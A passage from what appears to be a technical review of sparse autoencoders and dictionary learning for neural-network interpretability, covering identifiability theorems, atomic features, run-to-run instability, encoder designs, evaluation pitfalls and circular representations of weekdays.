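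That last comparison concerns the worst concept and the worst input, so typical performance could still be good. The extra interference seems to come from what the models learned, because autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model stayed within 0.7% of the floor. Some of this interference may be useful. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models place related concepts at meaningful angles, though its evidence comes from a fairly small set of concepts.

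The loss function can also greatly affect interference. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and found that squared error led to 19 to 32 times the minimum interference. A loss based on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, brought interference almost to the minimum.

Other trained networks may not need superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate an effective number of features from each feature's share of a sparse autoencoder's total activity. A hundred equally active features count as 100, and the number is lower if a few dominate. In small networks that carry out simple algorithms, they found no more effective features than neurons, probably because the inputs are not sparse. The measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer in toy models, but in real networks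 its accuracy depends on whether the autoencoder found the right features.

Storing a concept is also easier than computing it. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of yes-or-no functions. A network of fixed depth and width w can compute at most on the order of w²/log w of them, whereas the number of answers a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. A layer might therefore have room for far more concepts than the network can compute.

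These theorems also do not require the concepts to be meaningful. They treat z as a list of mostly zero numbers, and would apply equally well if each entry recorded an arbitrary property, such as whether a picture's file size is divisible by some large prime. They assume that the decoder knows the dictionary, but a researcher studying a trained network usually has only the representations.

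## Is there only one way to split a representation into concepts?

The equation f(x) = A z(x) does not determine A and z by itself. If R is any invertible m × m matrix, then

A z = (A R)(R⁻¹ z)

so the dictionary AR, with the codes R⁻¹z, reproduces every representation exactly as well as the original pair. In the earlier example with "striped" at (1, 0) and "furry" at (0, 1), strengths of 3 and 1 give the same point as strengths of 2 and 1 on the mixtures (1, 1) and (1, −1), and nothing in the equation favours either pair.

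### How sparsity removes the freedom

Suppose each input has only one of the two concepts. All the representations then lie on the horizontal and vertical axes. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) can still produce (3, 0), but only if both are active, each at strength 1.5. If we allow just one active direction per input, the directions have to lie along the two axes.

When several concepts are active at once, we can find their directions from the intersections of the subspaces they span. Let "striped", "furry" and "outdoors" be the three axes of three-dimensional space, with two of them active in every input. The representations lie on three planes, one for each pair of concepts. Any other dictionary of three directions, used two at a time, must produce the same three planes. The striped–furry plane and the striped–outdoors plane meet along the "striped" direction. In the other dictionary,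 these two planes also meet along one of its directions, so that direction must be "striped" too.

The remaining choices in how to split a representation are harmless. We can list the concepts in a different order, or double a direction's length and halve its strengths. Requiring non-negative strengths prevents us from flipping a direction, which would turn "striped" into "not striped".

Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove a general version in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* They assume, as in compressed sensing, that the dictionary never gives two different codes with at most k active concepts the same representation. If the data also include every set of k concepts, each with k + 1 randomly drawn lists of strengths, then with probability one only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its concepts. In the three-plane example, that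 means three points per plane, or nine in total. Two points per plane would not be enough, because any two points lie on some plane through the origin.

An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein used the same number of examples but assumed that the competing dictionary also satisfied the condition. Hillar and Sommer assume this only for the true dictionary. Both theorems require more than 10⁵⁴ examples when 10 concepts out of a million are active.

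Fewer examples can be enough when the codes are random. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) proves that about n log n examples determine a dictionary of n concepts in n dimensions with high probability. For n = 1,000, that is roughly 7,000 examples, ignoring constants. The result doesn't cover superposition, where concepts outnumber dimensions.

### Atomic features

The classical theorems assume a perfect fit and compare dictionaries with the same size m and the same number of active concepts k. In practice, researchers know neither number. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), who also proved the k² bound on linear read-out, ask in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* what happens when both can vary.

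They assume that f(x) = A z(x) holds exactly for every input, where the concept strengths in z(x) are non-negative and at most k of them are nonzero. The columns of A are the concept directions, and each has length one. For some fixed γ > 0, every list v with at most 2k nonzero entries also satisfies ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖, which keeps different codes from producing nearly identical representations. A competing dictionary must meet the same requirements, but with m′ directions and at most k′ active at a time.

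If the codes are rich enough, Peng and colleagues prove the following:

- A competitor with the same m and k is the same dictionary in a different order.
- No competitor can have k′ below k.
- A competitor with fewer than m directions needs k′ to be at least 2k.

They therefore call the concepts in A atomic features. Removing even one direction doubles the number of concepts that some input requires. For almost every choice of directions, the increase is much larger. In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary 10% smaller would need at least 309 active directions for some inputs.

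An informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and has to describe each day's view in as few words as possible. The single word "sidewalktree" would cover the usual view, but a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of one. The vocabulary would also be no smaller than one made up of "sidewalk" and "tree".

The proof links each original direction to the competitor's directions needed to build it. Any k original directions can be active together, so one set of k′ competing directions must produce all their combinations. Those k directions therefore have at most k′ links in total. Any group of up to 2k original directions is linearly independent, so it must link to at least as many competing directions as it has members. Peng and colleagues show that if k′ is below 2k, the same is true for groups of every size. Hall's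 theorem, a standard result about matchings, then pairs every original direction with a different competing one, so the competitor must have at least as many directions as the original.

Data are "rich enough" if every set of k concepts occurs, with strengths so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional slices contains all the resulting codes. Smith's coloured shapes show that uniqueness can fail when concepts combine in restricted ways. They can be described with six directions or with nine, and using nine halves the number active per input. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the shapes aren't rich enough. No shape is both red and blue, and if the strengths never vary, all blue squares sit at a single point. No finite set of texts is rich enough when k is at least 2, because finitely many points always lie on finitely many lines, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

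### What a dictionary that is too small recovers

A real dictionary probably has fewer directions than the network has concepts, and it fits only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which concept i is active, and let T(m′) be the sum of these shares over all concepts except the m′ most common. A learned dictionary of size m′ recovers concept i, both its direction and the inputs that activate it, if

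pᵢ ≥ C · T(m′)

where the constant C doesn't depend on either dictionary's size. So as dictionaries grow, they should recover more concepts, starting with the most common.

A dictionary that keeps only the m′ most common concepts has error at most proportional to T(m′). Any dictionary with error about as low must represent most combinations of common concepts almost exactly, so it spans nearly the same planes. The intersections of these planes isolate the individual concepts.

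The theorem requires the correct k and an error within a constant factor of the best possible for that size. For any two concepts, each must also sometimes occur without the other. Even then, the guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common concept occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i², a dictionary of 10,000 directions is guaranteed to recover only on the order of 100 concepts. If frequencies fall no faster than 1/i, the theorem gives no useful guarantee. In simulations, trained dictionaries recovered a much larger share of the concepts than the theorem guarantees.

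Parent and child concepts break the requirement that concepts occur separately. For example, if all cats are pets, "cat" never occurs without "pet". The third theorem covers families with one parent and two children, where the parent and exactly one child are active whenever the family is. If the family is common enough, a large dictionary has a separate feature for the parent and for each child, active on the same inputs as that concept.

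This third result does not fix the directions, because

2·pet + 1·cat = 3·pet + 1·(cat − pet)

Both sides use two directions, and both are active for the same animals. The "cat" direction can therefore contain any negative amount of "pet". This makes no difference to someone who only reads which concepts are active, but adding "cat − pet" to a representation would have a different effect from adding "cat".

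Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of the theorems, and an AI system then proved the final versions. The proof checker Lean has verified the proofs.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn each text into a single vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. They counted two features as a match if the angle between their directions was at most about 46 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.7).

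If larger SAEs add rarer concepts to the common ones, many features of a small SAE should recur in every larger one. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs did. The table also gives the overlap between two Gemini SAEs of equal size that started from different random weights.

| SAE size | Recur in every larger SAE, Gemini | Recur in every larger SAE, Nemotron | Match a second run of the same size, Gemini |
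| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The middle row is the most favourable of the three. The share is lower at 32,768, even though those features had to recur in only two larger SAEs. But at that size, the Gemini features recurred after a change of size almost as often as they did when only the starting weights changed.

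The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the concepts that are common in both. SAEs with 16,384 features each, trained on five different collections, shared 26 to 59% of their features. Principal components shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%, but they are an easy baseline to beat because they are arbitrary when several directions have nearly equal variance. Some of the collections also overlap, and the largest contains all the others.

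To test the prediction about parents and children, Peng and colleagues used three known hierarchies: words grouped by their first letter and first two letters, cities by continent and country, and species by biological classification from kingdom to genus. For each category, they looked for the single feature that best identified its members and scored it on examples they had set aside. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 features, so large SAEs did not lose broad categories by representing narrow ones.

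### Why do two runs disagree?

These results seem to conflict with earlier findings that SAE features are unstable. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features, and two with 131,072 features each, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other.

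The features found in only one run were often easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the feature paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the representations, but not a list of the features the model uses.

The recovery principle guarantees agreement only on common concepts, and larger dictionaries have more room for rare ones, on which runs may differ. The seed comparison by Peng and colleagues is consistent with this: the overlap falls from 91.8% to 54.5% as the SAEs grow. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features, the features that recurred in all larger SAEs also tended to be more common than those that didn't. When one of each was chosen at random, the recurring feature was the more common one 80 to 92% of the time.

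Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. Paulo and Belrose found that all nine runs tended to share the most active features, but that many unshared features were active more often than the average shared one.

Another part of the explanation may be that directions are still partly free to rotate. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Paulo and Belrose used other models and required the read-out weights to match as well as the directions, so their figure is not directly comparable with this one.

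Gerasimov and colleagues then compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

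The unstable features were more reproducible as a group than individually. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost as well in another, and the subspace spanned by one run's unstable directions also captured those from other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different runs produce different axes within the same region. The classifier is better evidence for this than the subspace fit, because the unstable directions had an effective rank of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a subspace that large would capture about 60% of the squared length of even random vectors.

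### Why do broad features split?

Feature splitting is a different challenge because the features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary, which the researcher chooses. In one example, an SAE had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three, one active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had been missing information, as the recovery principle predicts. Others duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, in a finer or more composite form. The researchers also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and found that many were themselves combinations. A feature for "Einstein", for example,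 broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Leask and colleagues attribute such composites to the pressure for sparsity, which in Smith's example favours one direction per coloured shape. They conclude that no size is correct in general and that researchers should choose one that suits the task.

Peng and colleagues reply that composites, which they call molecules, are a temporary stage. For example, an SAE with room for one direction to represent "pet", "cat" and "dog" learns a mixture of all three that is active for every pet. With room for two, it learns "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", and the general pet feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn the separate concepts, and the general feature returns. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in the Gemini SAEs for words that begin with "a". The table shows how often the best "a" feature was active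 on test words with four different beginnings.

| SAE size | "ab…" | "ah…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

But the largest SAE could also use more features per text, 128 compared with 32 for the two smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every size, the dip disappeared, so splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active features. The pet example also suggests this. If "pet" and "cat" always have the same strengths, "pet + cat" reproduces every cat perfectly with one active feature. Separate directions help only if the strengths vary independently and the limit allows both features to be active.

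This reply also makes the theory harder to refute. The recovery principle does not predict the size at which a lost parent should return, so one can always attribute a persistent composite to a dictionary that is too small or a limit that is too strict. The tests confirm three consequences of assuming that atomic features exist, but they do not show that such features exist. Recurring features could have other causes, such as groups of similar texts that any sparse method would pick out. The experiments cover only the final vectors of two embedding models, not the middle layers of language models, where most of the evidence for instability comes from.

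### The same dictionary can give different codes

The comparisons so far have mostly been between dictionaries, but a person checking a prediction reads the code z(x). Two runs can agree on the directions but disagree about which are active. This can happen with the earlier dictionary that includes "wet" if strengths can be negative, because two different pairs of concepts can then give the same point.

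Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this problem is unavoidable for some dictionaries. For these dictionaries, any continuous rule an SAE uses to compute codes has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well with different concepts active. They also give conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique. These conditions require that any code using only the concepts active in at least one of two randomly chosen inputs have nearly the same length as the representation it produces. This requirement is easier to satisfy than the classical condition because it covers only combinations of concepts that occur in the data.

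If two SAEs satisfy this, reconstruct almost every input with a small error, and are given inputs with varied enough combinations and strengths, then their dictionaries and codes agree approximately, apart from order and sign. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

Nelson and colleagues then changed the standard SAE in three steps to bring it closer to these conditions. The table shows the overlap between the concepts that two runs marked as active, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each artificial data point is a sum of 40 out of 4,096 random directions.

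| Version of the SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Also a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Also a five-step calculation of the codes | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The full version recovered almost the same codes every time on the artificial data, but on real representations it was the least stable of the four, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute this instability to the training procedure. Another possible explanation is that these representations are not sums of 40 out of 4,096 directions. The theorem guarantees little here, because the full version's error was 15 to 19% of the squared length of the representations.

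### Do different models share the same concepts?

Each theorem concerns a single function f, so none requires different models to share a decomposition, though we might expect them to if the decomposition reflects something real. Researchers have found that different models often represent the same inputs in similar ways, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes shared sparse codes as the reason. In this account, different models assign an object the same attributes but give those attributes different directions and strengths.

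Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 30 representations from text, image and combined image–text models, then compared the representations on captioned photographs. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each representation and measured how many were the same. The overlap was usually higher for the SAEs' sparse codes than for the original vectors, especially between image and text models. The few exceptions were mostly pairs of models that handle the same kind of data.

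Sparsity may not be the only reason the models agree. Bangachev and colleagues also dropped features that were active on more than 10% of the items, and they report that subtracting the average vector and rescaling alone improved agreement for every pair of models. Text models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. They attribute this to noise that shrinks as a model sees a word more often, which would also make rare concepts harder to recover consistently.

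Nearest neighbours show that two codes group the inputs similarly, but not that individual features correspond. Peng and colleagues compared features directly in their largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features (8%) had a partner in the other model whose strength across texts correlated with theirs at 0.7 or higher. About 27,000 (21%) had one at 0.5 or higher. The matches included specific concepts such as mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. Even two SAEs trained on the same Gemini vectors, each with a quarter as many features, failed to match on nearly half of them, so the low percentages don't show that the models have mostly different concepts.

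## How are concepts extracted from a trained network?

Even if only one dictionary fits the data, an algorithm still has to find it. Most methods start from sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field used in 1996 to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Sparse coding looks for the dictionary A and the codes z that minimise

½ ‖f(x) − A z‖² + λ (z₁ + … + zₘ)

summed over all inputs, where strengths can't be negative and each direction has length one. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength, which pushes weak concepts to exactly zero, and λ controls how strong this pressure is. Without the limit on length, one could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

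Algorithms usually alternate between two steps. They hold the dictionary fixed and find the best code for each input, then hold the codes fixed and adjust the dictionary to reduce the error.

### Finding the code for one input

Iterative thresholding starts from z = 0 and repeats the update

z ← ReLU(z + η Aᵀ(f(x) − A z) − ηλ)

The residual, f(x) − A z, is the part of the representation that the code doesn't yet explain. Multiplying the residual by Aᵀ gives its dot product with every direction. The update adds a multiple of the matching dot product to each strength, subtracts a fixed amount for the penalty, and sets any negative result to zero. The step size η must be small enough to prevent overshooting.

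The representation (3, 4) has dot products of 3, 4 and 5 with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 1 and η = ½, the first update gives strengths of 1, 1.5 and 2. The residual is then (0.8, 0.9), and its dot products are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2. Only the third exceeds the penalty of 1, so the third strength grows while the others shrink. After 21 updates only the third direction is active, and its strength approaches 4.

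The third direction explains the input perfectly at strength 5, so the penalty selects the right direction but makes its strength too small. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured this shrinkage in an SAE trained with the same kind of penalty. Refitting the strengths without changing which features were active raised them by 22.5% on average.

Matching pursuit avoids the penalty by adding one direction at a time. It picks the direction with the largest dot product with the residual, uses that dot product as the strength, subtracts the direction times its strength from the residual, and repeats. For (3, 4), it picks the third direction at strength 5 and stops because the residual is then zero.

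Orthogonal matching pursuit also recalculates the strengths of all the directions chosen so far after each pick. Suppose the input is (3, 5), which is the third direction at strength 5 plus the second at strength 1. Both methods first pick the third direction at 5.8, which is too high because the second direction points partly the same way. This leaves a residual of (−0.48, 0.36), so both pick the second direction next. Ordinary matching pursuit gives the second direction a strength of 0.36 and leaves the third at 5.8, while orthogonal matching pursuit refits both and recovers the original strengths of 1 and 5.

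These methods favor the sparsest explanation, which can be wrong. If (3, 4) came from "striped" at strength 3 and "furry" at strength 4, all three methods would still select only the third direction.

### A sparse autoencoder takes one step

Running such a procedure on billions of representations is slow. Buchanan (2025), in *Learning Deep Low-Dimensional Models from High-Dimensional Data*, derives the SAE as a shortcut. If iterative thresholding starts from zero and stops after one update, the code is ReLU(ηAᵀf(x) − ηλ). An SAE keeps this form but learns the weights:

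z = ReLU(Wᵀf(x) + b) and f(x) ≈ D z

Gradient descent adjusts the encoder weights W, the offsets b and the decoder D together. The columns of D are the dictionary.

The table compares the methods on (3, 4). The one-step encoders use the dictionary's own directions as weights and a step size of 1.

| Method | Strengths | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching pursuit | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) |
| Iterative thresholding, λ = 1 | 0, 0, 4 | (2.4, 3.2) |
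| One step, no threshold | 3, 4, 5 | (6, 8) |
| One step, keeping the two largest | 0, 4, 5 | (3, 8) |

Without a threshold, the one-step encoder activates all three directions, and its reconstruction is twice the input. It counts the same content repeatedly because it never subtracts what one direction has already explained. Learned encoder weights can correct part of this. With weights (1, −0.75), for example, the first feature would stay off for (3, 4) but still give 3 for (3, 0).

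A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with more features than input dimensions can't recover the correct code for every input built from at most k features when k is at least 2, even in cases where compressed sensing can. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. The encoder computes m weighted sums, one per feature, from only d input numbers. The sums therefore lie in a d-dimensional subspace, and applying a simple nonlinear function to them can't produce every possible sparse code. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap, because the SAE learns one encoder for all inputs instead of solving for each input's code separately. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), closing the gap requires an encoder that is both expressive enough and trained well enough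 to find the best code for each representation.

The theorem covers all possible sparse codes, so the gap could be small for the inputs that occur in practice. But O'Neill and colleagues also found that encoders with extra layers gave more accurate codes on artificial data and could give more interpretable features on GPT-2.

### Each type of SAE suits a different geometry

SAEs differ mainly in how they make the code sparse. The original type uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty. JumpReLU sets feature strengths below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, while TopK keeps the k largest. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input, so some inputs can have more active features than others.

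*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that the choice of activation function affects which concepts an SAE can find. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from everything else. A TopK feature is active only when its value is among the k largest, which gives it a more flexible, cone-shaped region. TopK therefore works best for concepts that differ in angle, but it uses the same number of features for a simple concept as for a complicated one.

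One test of this used clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin but not those near it. A feature's F1 score is 1 if it is active on all of a concept's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 for a separable cluster but at most 0.5 for an inseparable one. In a second test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

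Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which computes its code from the distances between the input and learned reference points. It reached an F1 of 1 for both kinds of cluster. This is good evidence that the encoder matters, but every point in these tests belongs to exactly one concept. They did not test SpaDE on the case where several concepts add up, as they do in the model f(x) = A z(x). Some concepts also need several dimensions, so a direction may not be the right unit at all.

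### Correlated concepts

One-step encoders also have trouble with concepts whose directions are similar. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single step is guaranteed to find the right concepts only if their directions are nearly orthogonal. The paper's alternative, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit as the encoder and trains the dictionary through all the pursuit steps. After each step picks a direction, the residual is perpendicular to it, so a near-duplicate of that direction has a dot product close to zero with the residual in the next step.

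On handwritten digits, the directions MP-SAE learned overlapped more than those the one-step SAEs learned, but the directions it used for any one image overlapped less. It first selected shapes resembling whole digits, then added pen strokes.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests the method on an artificial tree of 20 concepts, with 11 parents and nine children split evenly among three of them. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs learned child directions that pointed towards their parents. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size to preserve broad concepts, kept parents and children apart but made siblings point away from each other. MP-SAE recovered both relationships when siblings overlapped slightly or moderately, but not when they overlapped strongly.

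In four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, MP-SAE reconstructed the representations better than the other SAEs with the same number of active features. Each extra step can only reduce the error, so a user can choose the number of features after training. By contrast, a TopK SAE can get worse if k differs from its training value. MP-SAE is slower, though, because it searches the dictionary again for every active feature. It is also greedy, so it can't undo a bad early choice.

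### When the concepts are not sparse enough

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that an SAE can learn every concept's direction correctly and still return the wrong strengths. They analyse SAEs that use the same directions for encoding and decoding, without offsets. One of their examples has three concepts in two dimensions. The first concept has one dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 give the representation (0.5, 0.2), from which the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second concept, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing.

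No encoder could do better in this case, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same representation. In the other example, the encoder itself fails. Three directions lie 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so the representation is the same as for strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A better method could find those strengths, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

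Cui and colleagues prove that these problems disappear in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active concept. The proof assumes all directions are at least 90 degrees apart. At most 2d directions can satisfy this in d dimensions, so the result doesn't cover the much larger dictionaries that superposition allows. For less sparse concepts, Cui and colleagues suggest giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that many concepts share, which made features more interpretable in their experiments.

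Directions can be easier to recover than codes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on data generated from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE was given the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while BatchTopK recovered only three directions, although it explained about 67% of the variation. When some concepts were much more common than others, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7 to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

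A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right concepts. TopK succeeded on the first dataset, so the data contained enough information to find them, and the other SAE types must have failed because of their training or design.

### Why training gets stuck

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how training fails. Two concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), occur one at a time at strength 1. The SAE has two features, and only the stronger one can be active. Suppose the first feature has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½), while the second has only zeros. The first feature is then active for both concepts and reconstructs each as (½, ½), for a total squared error of 1. One feature per concept would reduce the error to zero.

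Gradient descent doesn't find that solution. The first feature is at (½, ½), the best single compromise between the two concepts, so changing it can't reduce the error. The second feature is never active (researchers call such a feature dead), so small changes to its weights have no effect and it receives no training signal.

Tang and colleagues prove that similar traps exist for every way of dividing the concepts among features that gives at least one feature several concepts, as long as some encoder can produce that division. They call these traps partial minima, because changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce the error. Training changes both together, so it may escape some of them. A common remedy is to reset dead features so that they point towards badly reconstructed inputs. In an SAE with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the final loss.

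The theory also helps explain feature absorption, in which a general feature is unexpectedly inactive for some cases it should cover. A "dog" feature might be active for every breed except border collies, which have a feature of their own. Someone reading the code could wrongly conclude that a border collie is not a dog. Tang and colleagues prove that whenever an encoder can group several subconcepts under one feature, an encoder can also split one of them off in this way.

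Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties some features to known directions, such as the average representation of a class. On artificial data, it raised TopK's recovery of the remaining concepts from 84.9% to 87.6%. On CLIP's image representations, recovery rose from 0% to 24%. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers used class averages both as anchors and to define the true concepts.

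### Would similar features appear without learned concepts?

Researchers often judge SAE features by asking a language model to describe each one from examples, then testing whether the description predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to SAEs trained on Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The scores were often close to those for the trained models, especially when the models were larger. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

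The random networks had learned nothing, so their features must come from the text and the network's architecture. These features were simpler, mostly responding to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. A description can therefore be accurate even if the feature only detects a particular word.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, they kept each decoder direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, this version scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model's output, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for a normal SAE. The constraint still leaves room for learning, because a direction that starts perpendicular to a concept can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. When they froze the directions completely, the editing score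 fell to around 0.6, and in JumpReLU SAEs the explained variation fell from 85% to 58%. Learning the directions therefore helps, but the usual scores overstate how much an SAE has discovered.

Testing many features also produces false findings, because among 32,768 features, some will correlate with any label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies that have the same correlations with each other as the real features but no additional information about the label. A classifier receives both, and a real feature counts as a discovery only if its weight exceeds its copy's by a set margin. The margin keeps the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen level, here 10%.

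Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 movie-review sentences and selected 129 as related to sentiment. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also go unselected because its effect is weak or another feature carries the same information. The 10% guarantee from the knockoffs is only approximate, because it relies on feature strengths following a bell-shaped distribution, and most of them are zero.

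### Finding a feature and showing that it has an effect

A feature can also have the right direction but never be active when its concept is present. Bal tested this in a toy network that stores 22 concepts in eight dimensions, matching each concept to the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction and counting a cosine of at least 0.90 as a success. Bal then presented each concept alone, set the matching feature to zero and measured the change in the network's output.

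A well-trained SAE had matches for all 22 concepts, but two of the matching features were never active for their concept, despite absolute cosines above 0.999. The network had stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned only one direction for each pair. Because a feature's strength can't be negative, it was active for only one of the two concepts. The matching rule ignored the cosine's sign, so it counted both as found. A rule that included the sign would have counted two concepts as missing.

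These features could still influence the output. Subtracting a feature's direction from the representation strengthened the missing concept, even though the feature's activity didn't indicate when that concept was present. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a feature can be used to monitor a concept.

In a poorly trained SAE, 3 of 18 matches were inactive. Bal's abstract gives a figure of 77%, but this comes from an earlier run and includes matches that didn't meet the 0.90 standard. In an SAE for GPT-2, only 7 of 83 concepts had a match, and one of the matches was inactive. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common inactive matches are in real models.

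## Is the right unit a direction, a curved surface or a neuron?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can only find directions, because they build everything from directions with adjustable strengths. If a concept takes some other form, better training won't help them find it. In 2026 some researchers argued that many concepts need several dimensions each, so one direction is too small a unit. Others argued that the network's own neurons are already meaningful, so learning a dictionary of directions is unnecessary.

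### Why the days of the week form a circle

The best-known concepts that don't fit on a line are cyclic. Lee and colleagues list studies that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Other studies found numbers arranged along a spiral.

The earlier model of word vectors suggests one reason for the circle. Suppose that the entry for two days in the co-occurrence table depends only on how far apart they are in the week, so that Monday is as close to Sunday as it is to Tuesday. Let the entry be 3 for a day with itself, 2 for days one step apart, 1 for two steps and 0 for three. The eigenvectors of this table are waves that run around the week:

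| Pattern over the seven days | Number of such patterns | Eigenvalue of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same value for every day | 1 | 9 |
| One wave per week | 2 | 5.05 |
| Three waves per week | 2 | 0.64 |
| Two waves per week | 2 | 0.31 |

The first pattern gives every day the same coordinate, so the two patterns with one wave per week determine the shape. If Monday is day 0, they put day t at

(cos(2πt/7), sin(2πt/7))

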